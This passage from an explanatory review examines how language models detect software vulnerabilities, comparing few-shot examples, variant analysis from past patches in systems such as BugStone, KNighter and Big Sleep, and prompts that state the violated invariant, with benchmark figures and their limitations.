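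The Python result is the best sign that examples can do more than shift the model's threshold for flagging code. GPT-5-mini flagged 32 of the 38 vulnerable functions both without examples and with similar ones, but the similar examples cut its false alarms on the 38 safe functions from 12 to 2. With random examples, it raised 7 false alarms and flagged only 29 of the vulnerable functions. The test is small, and GPT-5-mini ran only once. On PyVul, a larger Python set, the thesis reports 61.5% accuracy for Qwen with similar examples, well below its 79.2% on SVEN.

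The JavaScript gains are less impressive than they look. About 72.5% of the test programs are vulnerable, so labelling every program vulnerable would be more accurate than Qwen was with similar examples. Qwen's recall rose from 16% to 87%, but its precision implies that its false positive rate also rose, from about 6% to 69%. The gap between recall and false positive rate therefore grew only from 10 to 18 points. GPT-5-mini's gap grew more, from 26 to about 45 points, but random examples helped as much as similar ones. The examples may have helped only by clarifying what the dataset counts as a vulnerability.

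Hannan and colleagues found little benefit in C and C++, and suggest that models may need retraining or fine-tuning for these languages. The language may not be the only reason, because Qwen improved by 16 points on DiverseVul, which is also C and C++. DiverseVul is unpaired, whereas PrimeVul and the C part of SVEN consist of pairs of vulnerable and patched code. Yet Gemma's accuracy on DiverseVul fell from 61.9% to 51.2% with similar examples. The Python functions in SVEN are also paired, so pairing can't fully explain the results either.

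### Changing the answer without improving it

Learn-from-Mistakes shows that examples can greatly change how often a model flags code as vulnerable. Qwen labelled almost every PrimeVul function safe when it had no examples, but labelled every function vulnerable when the prompt included 20 of its own mistakes. Its accuracy was 50% both times, but its F1 rose from 0.4% to 66.7%.

The labels of the examples in the prompt are a likely cause. The method picks examples from the model's mistakes without balancing their labels. A model that calls all code safe makes mistakes only on vulnerable code, so its prompt starts to fill with examples whose answer is "yes".

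A variant of the method went through the training data five times and kept as examples only the programs that the model got wrong every time. With these examples, Gemma flagged 3.4% of the vulnerable PrimeVul functions and Qwen flagged 86.4%. With programs that each model had got right every time, Gemma flagged 88.6% and Qwen flagged 3.4%. Accuracy stayed between 48.9% and 50.1%. The choice of examples therefore changed most of the verdicts but did not help the models tell vulnerable functions from safe ones.

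The researchers also combined mistakes with similar programs and described the results as more stable. Some of that stability comes from models flagging nearly everything. On DiverseVul, one combination raised Gemma's F1 from 47.2% to 66.7%, the score a detector would get by flagging everything, while its accuracy fell from 61.9% to 51.5%. On the Python functions, the best combination for GPT-5-mini only matched the 89.5% accuracy of similar programs alone.

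### Naming a flaw that is known to be there

*Retrieval-Augmented Few-Shot Prompting Versus Fine-Tuning for Code Vulnerability Detection* (Trad and Chehab, 2025) reports larger benefits, but on a different task. Every test snippet was vulnerable, and the prompt stated this. Gemini 1.5 Flash had to identify which of four CWEs applied: two kinds of buffer overflow, a pointer arithmetic error or a null pointer dereference. Several could apply to one snippet, and an exact match required naming all of them and no others.

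| Method | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, no examples | 17.4% | 36.35% |
| Gemini, 10 random examples | 38.9% | 65.69% |
| Gemini, 10 similar examples | 48.6% | 71.43% |
| Gemini, 20 similar examples | 52.6% | 74.05% |
| Gemini, fine-tuned | 33.1% | 59.31% |
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | 84.8% | 91.22% |
| Copying the labels of the most similar example | 41.8% | not given |

Ten similar examples raised F1 by 35 points and ten random ones raised it by 29, so most of the gain didn't depend on similarity. Random examples can show which labels are common and which tend to occur together. That helps on a four-label task even if the model learns nothing new about the flaws.

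The bottom row is a useful baseline because it uses no language model except the one that makes the embeddings. Copying the labels of the single nearest example gave more exact matches than Gemini with ten random examples, and only seven points fewer than Gemini with ten similar ones. Gemini may also have copied some labels from the examples in its prompt.

Prompting beat fine-tuning for Gemini but not for the much smaller CodeBERT. Google's service fine-tuned Gemini on 2,000 examples with default settings. The study therefore doesn't show that prompting is better than fine-tuning in general. It also can't show whether examples help a model tell vulnerable code from safe code, because Trad and Chehab left out all the safe functions.

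### Near copies and lookalikes

A similar example is most useful when the new code is nearly a copy of it. If a project repeats a faulty function under another name, the old function's label is probably right for the new one. Copying the label fails when a small difference makes the new code safe. Suppose the prompt contains the four-line use-after-free snippet, labelled vulnerable, and the test code is the version that points `name` at new text before printing it. A model that copied the label would wrongly mark the safe version as vulnerable.

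*Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) illustrates the same problem with reviews of a television show. "I despise this show for its lack of originality" shares most of its words with "I adore this show despite its lack of originality" but has the opposite label. An embedding that captured only wording would place the two reviews close together.

The evidence that near copies help is indirect but fairly consistent. In Ouchebara and Dupont's experiments, retrieval had a much larger advantage on BigVul than on PrimeVul, which has a stricter split, and label copying did well in Trad and Chehab's test.

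There is less evidence that similar examples mislead models. In Ouchebara and Dupont's experiment, replacing random examples with similar ones raised Llama's false-alarm rate from 10% to 27% on BigVul and from 16% to 30% on PrimeVul. Recall rose by more, however, so Llama may simply have become more likely to flag any function. With similar examples, Qwen flagged about 9% of the safe PrimeVul functions and 6% of the vulnerable ones, but this is a difference of only three or four functions. On the Python pairs in SVEN, false alarms fell. None of these studies reports whether errors were more common when the nearest example had the opposite label, so the danger is plausible but unproven.

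One possible remedy is to show both the vulnerable and the fixed version of a function, so that the example contains the difference that matters, as a seed patch does. *To Err is Machine* (Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 14 models on C and C++ functions from SVEN. The pairs slightly improved the best score of eight models. But no model exceeded 55% balanced accuracy with any prompt. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on vulnerable functions and its accuracy on fixed ones.

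These models are now old, and they misread code as well as choosing the wrong lesson from an example. In a manual review of 300 responses, Steenhoek and colleagues found that the models misread the safety check in half of the explanations that discussed one. An example that shows a missing check is little use to a model that can't recognise the check when it is present. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (2023) also reported that few-shot prompting did not work on real CVEs, and suggested that the models failed to extrapolate from the examples.

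### Which parts of the prompt influenced the answer?

Hannan's thesis gave Qwen vulnerable Python and JavaScript functions, with similar examples in the prompt, and tried to measure whether the model relied on the examples or on the flawed code. It used Layer Integrated Gradients, which gradually changes the input from an empty version of the prompt to the real one. The method scores each token's influence by measuring how sensitive the answer is to that token along the way.

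About 40% to 52% of the 50 most influential tokens were in the examples, and less than 2% were in the code that the patch changes. Hannan concludes that the examples take up much of the model's attention and that correct answers often don't depend on the vulnerable code.

The examples made up 71% to 82% of an average prompt, so they had fewer of the top tokens than they would by chance. The code changed by the patch made up 1% to 2.3% of the prompt, so its share of the top tokens was close to chance. The result gives no sign that Qwen concentrated on the flaw, but it doesn't show that the examples distracted it. The method also works poorly when the flaw is a missing check, because there is no token to score.

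### More examples and newer models

Published detection studies give little evidence on how many examples work best. Trad and Chehab found that scores kept improving with up to 20 similar examples, but only for naming known flaws. Ouchebara and Dupont tried 4, 6 and 10 and reported results only for 6, which they found the most effective and efficient. *QuiLL* (2025), a system that retrieves similar flaws and their patches, uses 5 because earlier work had found diminishing returns beyond that.

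Some 2026 studies match the examples to the bug class under test, but they don't isolate the effect of the examples. *Representation Matters* (2026) includes matching examples only when they fit in the space left in the prompt, and acknowledges that this confounds its comparison. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Trustworthiness Assessment of Web Applications*, Yarotskyi, Pereira and Campos (2026) gave models both short pieces of bad Java code for each security practice and the relevant CWE numbers in the same prompt, so any change in the verdicts could come from either the code or the numbers.

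Research on repairing flaws has compared examples more thoroughly. *VulKey* (2026) compares random and similar fixes from the same CWE, and warns that a model may imitate the code in an example instead of the principle behind the fix. *Not Just Any Example* (2026) compares random, similar and carefully screened fixes on 291 C and C++ repair tasks. It excludes fixes from the same family as the target so that near copies can't help. But repair starts with code that is known to be vulnerable, so neither design tests whether examples help a model recognise a flaw.

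No published detection study appears to make these comparisons with the frontier models of late 2026. Results from small models may not carry over to frontier models, because some small models had trouble using examples at all. Steenhoek and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter version of Code Llama often analysed the example instead of the function it was supposed to judge. The 13-billion version did this less often, and the 34-billion version never did. The largest version therefore followed the prompt better, but it was no better at finding vulnerabilities.

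## Can a model find more bugs like one already patched?

A system can use a single patch to search an entire program for similar bugs. Published systems have found many new bugs this way, mostly in code that misuses the same function as the original code. There is much less evidence that they recognise the same mistake when it involves different functions.

### Why bugs recur

Programmers repeat each other's mistakes. Wu and colleagues, who built a system called BugStone at IBM Research, found two main reasons in the history of the Linux kernel. Developers misunderstand how a function behaves, or they leave out a safeguard it needs, such as checking whether it succeeded. One kernel function, `pm_runtime_get_sync`, has led to more than ninety bugs, although the kernel's code calls it in only a few hundred places. It adds one to a usage counter even when it fails. Most similar functions do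 so only when they succeed, so developers often forget to undo the increment after a failure.

In large projects, the same mistake can remain elsewhere in the code for years after one instance is patched, because each maintainer looks after one part and people who report a bug usually care only about the one they ran into. Meanwhile, the public fix shows attackers what to look for.

Variant analysis is the search for other instances of a known bug, starting from its fix. Security researchers and attackers have long done this by hand. Google Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities, argued in 2024 that this task suits language models better than open-ended searching, because the model can start from a concrete theory that there is probably another bug like the previous one.

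Older tools search for copies of the vulnerable code. They can find copies with renamed variables and small edits, but they may miss another function that misuses the same helper function if the two have little else in common.

### From one patch to 197 places

BugStone combines a language model with conventional software, which first strips irrelevant details, such as email headers, from the seed patch and adds the whole function around the changed lines. The model then writes a short rule stating what callers of the misused function must do and what can go wrong if they don't. Conventional software finds every use of the misused function in the project. The model checks each use against the rule, and people review the ones it flags.

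In the paper's worked example, the seed patch is a 2016 fix to a network driver. The driver called `create_singlethread_workqueue`, which sets up a queue for background jobs. When memory is short, this call can fail and return NULL, an address that points to nothing. The driver used the result without checking it. In simplified form, the fix was:

```diff
  queue = create_singlethread_workqueue("nesewq");
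+ if (!queue)
+     goto clean_up;
```

The model turned this into a rule that callers must check the result before using it. The search found 197 places that use the function, and the model flagged 10 of them. Reviewers confirmed four of the 10 as violations, and three of those four were bugs like the original.

Kernel developers had already fixed this omission 16 times, one driver at a time, so finding three more from a single patch is useful. But six of the ten warnings were wrong, and the paper reports no review of the 187 places that the model cleared, some of which may also lack the check.

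### The rule, the patch or both

Wu and colleagues also tested the method on known bugs. They collected 1,910 kernel patches from 23 earlier bug-finding studies and identified 80 recurring patterns, which covered 850 of the patches. For each pattern, they set one patch aside as the seed. The other 770 provided pairs of code from before and after a fix.

They compared six kinds of prompt on six models. The table gives pairwise accuracy for four of the models. Random guessing would score 25%.

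| What the prompt contained | GPT-4.1 nano | Llama 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 20.0% | 17.3% | 29.1% | 37.3% |
| Code and seed patch | 50.9% | 63.9% | 71.9% | 77.8% |
| Code and a rule written by an expert | 67.7% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 79.9% |
| Code and BugStone's rule | 70.1% | 79.1% | 80.8% | 83.1% |
| The same, without asking for step-by-step reasoning | 23.7% | 79.5% | 74.6% | 83.5% |
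| Code, BugStone's rule and seed patch | 57.5% | 77.0% | 80.9% | 84.1% |

All six models scored higher with BugStone's rule than with the patch, by 5 to 19 points. Supplying both raised o4-mini's score by one point, made almost no difference to Claude's and lowered GPT-4.1 nano's by 12.6 points. The patch more than doubled the prompt's length, and Wu and colleagues think the patch's extra detail can distract a model.

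A model that gets only the patch has to work out what was wrong with the old code and then look for the same flaw in the new code. The gap between the two prompts was smallest for o4-mini, which suggests stronger models can do more of this generalising themselves. The sample is only six models, though, and all are now old.

The format of BugStone's rules may have contributed to their success. Wu and colleagues designed the format after studying more than 1,900 patches, apparently including the ones in the benchmark. They had already decided what a good rule should contain when the model filled in the details from each seed.

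Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped the weaker models most. Without it, Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 71.4% to 7.3%, because it labelled nearly everything safe. o4-mini reasons before it answers even when not prompted to, and its score hardly changed.

Wu and colleagues chose Llama 4 with BugStone's rule for their large search because it was much cheaper than the best models. In the benchmark, this combination had a precision of 92.2%, a recall of 85.8% and a pairwise accuracy of 79.1%. Those figures imply that it flagged about 7% of the patched versions, so its net score was close to 79 points. By comparison, Grok 4.3 had a net score of 21.7 in Cichoń and Dmitruk's test, where nobody told the models what to look for.

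The models may have seen many of these fixes in training. But most models did no better than guessing when given only the code, so memory alone can't have been enough.

A more serious limitation is that the bugs are so alike. Of the 80 rules, 34 require the caller to check whether a function failed, and 41 require it to clean up after a successful call if a later step fails. Llama 4 got 85.4% of pairs right for the first kind and 75.7% for the second, which involves following several paths through the code. Wu and colleagues also excluded 1,021 of the original 1,910 patches, including those involving complex dependencies between functions or design flaws in concurrent code. The benchmark therefore leaves out many of the bugs that would be the hardest test of generalisation.

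Llama 4 did not always trace the code correctly, even when it had the rule. It sometimes reported missing cleanup on a path that ended before the program had allocated anything. It also confused the functions `clk_prepare` and `clk_prepare_enable`. Most of the bugs it missed were in long functions, where it checked only some of the error paths.

### 22,568 warnings in the kernel

In the large search, Wu and colleagues applied 135 rules to the Linux kernel. BugStone collected 148,664 pieces of code that used the relevant functions, and Llama 4 flagged 22,568 of them (15.2%). Reviewers checked a random sample of 400 warnings and confirmed 246 (61.5%). The sampling error is about five percentage points either way, so the 22,568 warnings probably include between 12,800 and 15,000 true violations.

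This precision is well below the benchmark's 92.2%, but a fall is to be expected because faulty code is rarer in the kernel than in the benchmark, where it made up half of the snippets. Suppose that Llama 4 flagged faulty and correct code at the same rates as before, and that a share p of the kernel code was faulty. Then

0.152 = 0.858p + 0.073(1 − p)

which gives p ≈ 0.101. The expected precision is

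0.858 × 0.101 / 0.152 ≈ 57%

The observed 61.5% is slightly better than that.

Many of the confirmed violations are not vulnerabilities. Of the 246, 22 could make the kernel use an invalid address, 80 leak memory or some other resource, and 85 are type errors, such as storing a number in a type that may be too small for it. The remaining 59 include performance problems. Some violations are harmless. In one case, a function did not free memory after an error, but the functions that called it freed it. BugStone gives the model only one function at a time, so the model's input did not include those callers.

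The kernel run measured how often the warnings were right, but not how many bugs the system missed. Nobody checked a sample of the 126,096 pieces of code that Llama 4 cleared. Bugs that involved none of the functions named in the rules never reached the model.

### What a shared function name leaves out

Every candidate in BugStone's search uses the function or piece of code named in the rule. This makes the search practical, but it mostly tests the narrowest kind of generalisation, which is finding the same mistake in a new place. The model never has to recognise that mistake in code that uses a different function or construct. The task still takes more than matching text, because the surrounding code can be completely different and the missing step may belong in any of several places.

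A rule based on the four-line use-after-free snippet would direct BugStone to places that call `free`, not to the header file that contained the cause of the kernel bug CVE-2024-41010. Wu and colleagues say that BugStone can't currently handle use-after-free bugs that require reasoning across functions or threads.

BugStone-E2E, a newer system from the same group, draws its rules from many projects. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) describes how it turned 2,710 past fixes into 1,033 rules, merging those that described the same underlying condition. One rule draws on 13 CVEs from different Python projects that all passed outside data to a command shell without first making it safe. The search still starts from named functions, but rules learned from one project can be applied to others.

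This time the researchers also counted missed bugs. They searched an old version of wolfSSL, an encryption library, for 64 vulnerabilities that became public later. The table compares BugStone-E2E with three security agents that did not have its rules.

| System | Model | Found, out of 64 | Total findings reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| BugStone-E2E | GPT-5-mini | 33 | 103 |
| OpenAI's security scanner | GPT-5.5 | 22 | 52 |
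| Anthropic's reference system | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 26 or fewer |
| Visa's security agent | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 | 26 or fewer |

A small model with rules found more of the known flaws than larger models without them. It also reported about twice as many findings as the next system, which gave it more chances to be right. A finding counted as correct if it named the right file and function, even if it gave the wrong cause. The rules came from CVEs published between 2022 and 2026, and the account of the test doesn't mention excluding rules based on fixes for these same 64 flaws. If any of those rules remained, part of the result would come from looking up known answers.

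The systems missed 21 of the flaws altogether. One was the reuse of a number that must be different for each encrypted message. The mistake lies in the relationship between successive calls, not in any single call, and none of BugStone-E2E's rules could express it.

Results on Pillow, a Python library for images, were far worse. Of 21 vulnerabilities that became public after the tested version, only five reached the model. The search never collected the code for 14 of the others, in eight cases because no rule covered the relevant CWE, and an automatic filter discarded the remaining two. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues ran the system ten times. A typical run reported one of the five that reached the model, and the ten runs together reported four. The system missed most of the new bugs because the rules from past fixes did not lead the search to their code.

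The ten Pillow runs also show that a model's judgement of a possible variant can change from run to run. GPT-5-mini received the same 8,115 places each time and flagged between 125 and 147 of them. It flagged 243 different places across all the runs, but only 56 of them every time. Larger models also differed widely from each other. GPT-5.5 flagged 127 places in its single run, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged eight.

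In a separate search of 14 projects, the researchers tried to confirm the warnings by running the programs. Of the 2,125 warnings that went through this stage, 644 produced evidence such as a crash. The system rejected 1,099 as harmless or not exploitable. The other 382 looked plausible from the code but produced no evidence when run.

### Checkers written from patches

Asking a model about every use of a common function is expensive. The kernel function `devm_kzalloc`, which allocates memory for device drivers, appears more than 7,000 times. *KNighter* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead had a model write a program, called a checker, to do the searching. The checker works with the Clang Static Analyzer, an existing tool that follows possible paths through code without running it.

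The model first describes the bug pattern in the seed patch, then plans how to detect it, and finally writes the checker. KNighter runs the checker on the affected files from before and after the patch and counts the warnings. It accepts the checker as valid if

warnings before > warnings after, and warnings after < 50

This is a lenient version of a vulnerable-patched test, because a checker that raises 40 warnings before the patch and 39 after it would pass. KNighter therefore also runs each valid checker on the whole kernel. If the checker raises 20 or more warnings, a model examines five of them. If more than one is a false alarm, KNighter revises the checker.

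Yang and colleagues started with 61 kernel patches covering ten types of bug. KNighter produced valid checkers for 39 of them, and 37 of those checkers passed the second stage, 11 after revision. Sixteen of the 37 found no bugs. After a model filtered their warnings, the other 21 produced 90 reports, of which 61 were correct and 29 (32.2%) were false alarms.

The filter and the revisions matter a lot. In a sample of 79 warnings from the 39 valid checkers, only seven were real bugs. The filter kept all seven but also let through 22 false alarms.

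By the time of publication, KNighter's checkers had found 92 new kernel bugs, including 30 found by checkers based on a further 100 patches for null pointer errors. Developers had confirmed 77 and fixed 57, and 16 had CVE numbers. The bugs had been in the kernel for 4.3 years on average. Smatch, a widely used, human-written kernel checker, detected none of KNighter's confirmed true positives. It didn't treat `devm_kzalloc` as a function that can fail, although the past patches show that it can.

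One of the new bugs, CVE-2025-21715, was a use-after-free. The seed patch came from a network driver that freed a device structure while it still needed data stored inside it. The checker found a driver for different hardware with the same problem:

```c
free_netdev(ndev);          /* frees ndev and the data stored in it */
if (dm->power_supply)       /* dm is part of that data              */
    regulator_disable(dm->power_supply);
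```

This is harder to spot than a use of `ndev` itself, because the reader has to know that `dm` is freed along with it. But the new bug is still close to its seed, since both drivers call `free_netdev` too early while shutting down.

The new bugs are close to the patched ones partly by design. KNighter could have derived a general rule from the patches to `devm_kzalloc` about checking every pointer that might be null. Yang and colleagues chose narrower patterns because a model is more likely to write a correct checker for them. Their results can't show how far the model could have generalised if asked.

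The model seems to have had more trouble planning and writing checkers than understanding the seed. Of the 22 failures to produce a valid checker, Yang and colleagues attributed two to a wrong description of the bug, seven to a poor plan and 13 to faulty code. Only three of the seven use-after-free patches led to valid checkers, compared with seven of the eight double-free patches. The researchers say static analysis has particular trouble with code that runs in several threads, which would make many use-after-free bugs harder to detect however well the model understood them.

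A checker gives the same result every time, and people can read it to see what it covers. KNighter's checkers were also cheap to write, at about $0.24 per patch for the model. But KNighter didn't measure how many similar bugs its search missed, as with BugStone's kernel run. Other systems apply the same idea to different tools. QLCoder, for example, has a model use CVE records to write queries for the code scanner CodeQL.

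### A change that led to a different bug

Google's agent Big Sleep used past changes more loosely. Google's team gave the agent, running Gemini 1.5 Pro, recent changes to SQLite, a widely used database engine, along with the developers' descriptions, and asked it to look for related problems that remained. The agent could browse the source code and run the program in a debugger. In 2024, Google Project Zero reported that it had found an exploitable memory flaw. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day Google told them about it, before it appeared in an official release.

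The successful run started from a large change to how SQLite plans certain queries. The flaw was in a function used in this planning. One field normally holds a column number but can also hold −1, which has a special meaning. The function treated −1 as an ordinary column number, so it could write outside the bounds of an array.

Google Project Zero calls the new bug "only loosely related" to the seed change, and the agent's notes support this. At first they referred vaguely to incorrect handling of query conditions. The agent then adapted a test from the seed change and found a slightly different bug from the one it was looking for. It explained the cause clearly only after the program crashed.

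The seed change therefore seems to have helped mainly by leading the agent to the right part of a large program. That is useful, and human researchers often find bugs the same way. But it differs from recognising a known mistake in a new form, so the SQLite flaw is not clearly a variant in the strict sense.

The agent also had help unrelated to the seed. SQLite's developers had written a check for disallowed values into the function. Google's test version had such checks switched on, so the program stopped when the check failed and printed the violated condition. This must have made the cause much easier to identify. The team also noted that the model already had a lot of knowledge about SQLite.

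One success can't show how much the seed contributed. Google Project Zero did not report how many changes the agent had tried without success, or how it performed without any seed. The team tried to find the flaw again by fuzzing (running a program on many automatically generated inputs), but failed after 150 hours of processor time. Even so, the team thought a fuzzer designed for SQLite would probably be at least as effective as the agent.

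Google's later reports on Big Sleep cover its practical use more than variant analysis. Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, describes another SQLite flaw, which attackers already knew about and were preparing to use. The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* identifies the flaw as CVE-2025-6965. This time the search relied on intelligence about the attackers, and Joyce mentions no seed patch.

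By July 2026, Google was running Big Sleep and a second tool, CodeMender, every 24 hours on all new changes to Chrome. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), this stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users in May. These runs look for mistakes in new code, and those mistakes may or may not resemble earlier ones.

Chrome's security team has also built a separate agent that can consult all of the browser's past CVEs and its entire change history, so in principle it can use every earlier fix as a seed. But the team added the history along with several other improvements and has published no comparison of the agent with and without it. The agent appears to have made its best-known find, a flaw that had been in Chrome for more than 13 years, before the team added the history.

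## Does stating the violated rule help?

Someone who already knows which rule a bug breaks can state it, instead of leaving the model to work it out from a seed patch. When Anthropic did this for a set of past bugs, its model Claude Mythos 5 found nearly twice as many of them by reviewing code. But the model also learned where to search from the stated rule, so the gain does not come purely from better understanding.

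### Inferring a rule and applying it

To find a bug from its root cause, a model has to infer the rule, working out from the program's code, comments and purpose what it must always do. It also has to apply the rule by checking whether a particular piece of code can break it. For the kernel bug CVE-2024-41010, the model has to infer that the structure must stay in memory until its last user has finished, then recognise that a true-or-false field can't keep track of two users.

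A model that misses a bug when it hasn't been told the violated rule may be unable to infer the rule or unable to apply it. If it still misses the bug when the prompt states the rule, it has failed to apply the rule. Testing the same model on the same bugs with and without the rule therefore gives some idea of where the difficulty lies.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) makes this comparison for logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules, or invariants, that govern how it should work. A memory error often crashes the program, and a testing tool can detect the crash without any information about the program's purpose. A logic bug may only produce a wrong answer, such as slightly wrong colours from an image decoder, which a tool could not detect without the correct colours for comparison.

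### Twenty-one past bugs

*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the researchers used 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Nine came from the database engine SQLite, eight from the PNG image library image-png, and four from the compression programs zstd and Brotli. The model received the unpatched source code but not the patch. In the "blind" trials it had to infer the violated invariant, and in the "informed" trials the researchers supplied it.

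The researchers tried four methods with Claude Mythos 5. In agentic code review, the model reads the code as an agent and looks for mistakes. In an informal correctness proof, it tries to argue in ordinary language that the code always obeys a rule, and a step it can't justify may reveal a bug. The third method was fuzzing with the model's help, and the fourth was symbolic execution, in which software treats the program's inputs as unknowns and calculates which values would lead down each path. They ran each method three times per bug and counted the bug as found if any run succeeded.

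| Method | Found blind, out of 21 | Found informed, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

When given the invariant, Mythos 5 proved its way to all 13 bugs that its proofs had missed without it, finding each in at least one of three attempts. It could therefore apply the rule in every case, and its failures without the invariant came from not arriving at the right rule or not looking in the right part of the program. The invariant may have helped with proofs more than with code review because a proof needs a definite statement to prove, though a difference of a few bugs could also be chance.

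The 13 bugs listed for symbolic execution are little evidence of how well that method works, because the model found them while reading the source code and the symbolic execution software confirmed only two. Fuzzing found only one bug, even with the invariant. So the rule was most useful when the model reasoned about the code, which fits Anthropic's conclusion that the simplest methods worked best.

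Counting the best of three runs makes a single run look more reliable than it is. If every bug were equally hard and a run found it with probability q, the chance of finding it at least once would be

1 − (1 − q)³

For code review, 11 bugs out of 21 would then correspond to a q of about 22%, and 20 out of 21 to about 64%. These figures are rough because real bugs differ in difficulty, but they suggest that even an informed run could easily miss a bug.

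### A rule also narrows the search

An invariant chosen for a known bug reveals that the bug exists, what kind of misbehaviour to expect, and often where to look. If the rule is that sorting a table must not lose any rows, the model can ignore most of the database engine and read the sorting code. The informed trials supplied the reason and this guidance together, so the results don't separate their effects.

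The blind model also had many possible rules to consider, but only one counted towards its score. Antipov (2026) says in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, a Russian report on the study, that the models found 316 other distinct bugs in the old versions of these programs. Of those, 189 were already known or fixed, and Anthropic is passing the other 127 to the developers. A model that missed the benchmark bug may well have inferred a different rule and found a real violation of it, for which it got no credit. The blind scores therefore probably underestimate how well the models infer rules in general.

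The informed trials also can't show how often a model would report a violation in code that obeys the rule, because all the code in them broke it. Wu and colleagues' benchmark for BugStone included patched code, so it is better evidence that a rule helps a model tell faulty code from sound code, though it covers a much narrower range of mistakes.

### What counts as finding the bug

The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each run. The researchers then tested the patched and unpatched versions of the program on those inputs, and counted the bug as found if any input made the two versions return different results. This grading is more objective than asking another model to judge an explanation, because different results are direct evidence that the input reached the code the patch changed.

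A successful input doesn't show why the model chose it. Pogorelec notes that the researchers assumed such an input reflected correct reasoning about the violated invariant. This assumption is plausible for bugs that are hard to trigger by accident. The poor results of fuzzing are only weak evidence for it, because a fuzzer also needs a way to detect wrong answers among its many results and may have triggered some of the bugs without flagging them.

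A model can also trigger one bug while looking for another, as Google's Big Sleep did in SQLite. The same could have happened here, with 1,000 inputs per run. Conversely, a model that understood the violation but couldn't construct a suitable input would get no credit.

Some successes may come from memorisation. To check this, the researchers asked each model about all 21 bugs without giving it the source code, and Antipov reports that newer models have memorised some of them. Memorisation is a less likely explanation for the gap between blind and informed trials, because both used the same model. It could still contribute if the invariant led the model to recall a bug report from its training data.

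### Newer models need the rule less

The researchers also gave agentic code review to nine models without the invariant. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Found blind, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 15 |

Better memory may explain part of this rise, but the rest would have to come from inferring rules, applying them or searching more effectively. Mythos 5.2 already found 15 of the 21 bugs, so being told the rule could add at most six. BugStone's results also suggest that strong models have less to gain, since the advantage of a stated rule over the raw patch was smallest for the strongest model. Most of the 21 bugs come from two projects, so a difference as small as 13 versus 15 means little.

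### New bugs in systems that enforce rules

Memory can't explain the discovery of bugs that nobody had reported. Anthropic's researchers also searched current software, and Antipov describes the previously undisclosed flaws they found in four systems. In macOS, a flaw in a helper program for the Finder let an ordinary user take full control of the computer. Apple has fixed the flaw and attributes it to a race condition. In Caliptra, an open design for a hardware security module, an attacker could replace firmware after the module had checked it. Caliptra's developers have fixed this too.

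The largest numbers of violations were in two systems that enforce rules on other programs. One is the Linux verifier that checks small eBPF programs before the kernel runs them. The researchers used correctness proofs to find more than a hundred violations in it, including one from 2020 that could give a local user extra privileges. They also found several dozen type-safety violations in the compiler for the Rust programming language. In one case, the compiler accepted a program that used stack memory after it was released, which Rust's safety guarantees should prevent.

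That last bug leads to the same kind of error as the four-line use-after-free snippet, but the underlying mistake is in the compiler's checks. A model looking for a call to `free` followed by a use would miss it. This is good evidence that a model can go well beyond a familiar form, but weaker evidence that it can infer rules, because the verifier and the compiler have well-known purposes. The model had to work out many smaller rules inside them, but it didn't have to discover that they should reject unsafe programs.

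### When the model infers the wrong rule

A model that infers its own rules can also infer wrong ones, which produce false alarms even when applied carefully. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that infers rules for Python code from type annotations, documentation, comments and function names. It turns each rule into a test, and a testing tool generates many inputs to look for one that breaks the rule. If the test fails, the agent considers whether the code or the test is at fault before it reports a bug.

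The agent, running Claude Opus 4.1, produced 984 reports on more than 100 popular Python packages. In a later account, *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues say they selected 50 reports for review. They judged 56% of these valid, and 32% both valid and worth reporting to the developers. Each report came from a failed test, so many of the invalid ones presumably rested on a rule the code was never supposed to obey.

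Two of their examples show the difference. NumPy, a library for numerical work, has a function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, which contains only positive numbers. The agent knew this and exposed a real bug by finding that the function sometimes returned negative ones. It also reported a bug in a function that calculates the date of Easter, because the result was not always a Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, since the function was using a different calendar. The agent had correctly applied a rule that was wrong for that function.

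Maaz and colleagues conclude that when code relies on an unstated assumption, only its maintainers can decide the right rule. Anthropic's blind trials don't reveal this problem, because they don't penalise a wrong rule as long as another of the model's inputs exposes the bug.

Writing an inferred rule into the program makes the rule easier to test. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a system, CODE-AUGUR, that adds its inferred invariants to the source code as checks. A fuzzer then searches for inputs that make the checks fail, so it can detect a violation without an ordinary crash. On two benchmarks, the system found 34% to 370% more bugs than other agents. This suggests that rules can help fuzzing when they are written as precise checks. But the comparison is between complete systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the rules.

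### Rules drawn from past fixes

A system can also take its rules from bugs that people have already fixed, which comes closer to generalising from examples. BugStone does this for misused functions. *VulInstruct* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tries it for many kinds of vulnerability, using rules it calls security specifications, which are expectations about how code should behave to remain safe.

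VulInstruct gets its rules from two sources. A language model derives general rules from 1,338 pairs of vulnerable and patched code, and also writes a detailed analysis of how each flaw arose and how the patch removed it. For rules specific to a project or field, the system searches 173,070 CVE records for earlier flaws in related software and has the model state what those flaws have in common. A model scores everything retrieved for relevance, and the system discards low-scoring items before asking for a verdict.

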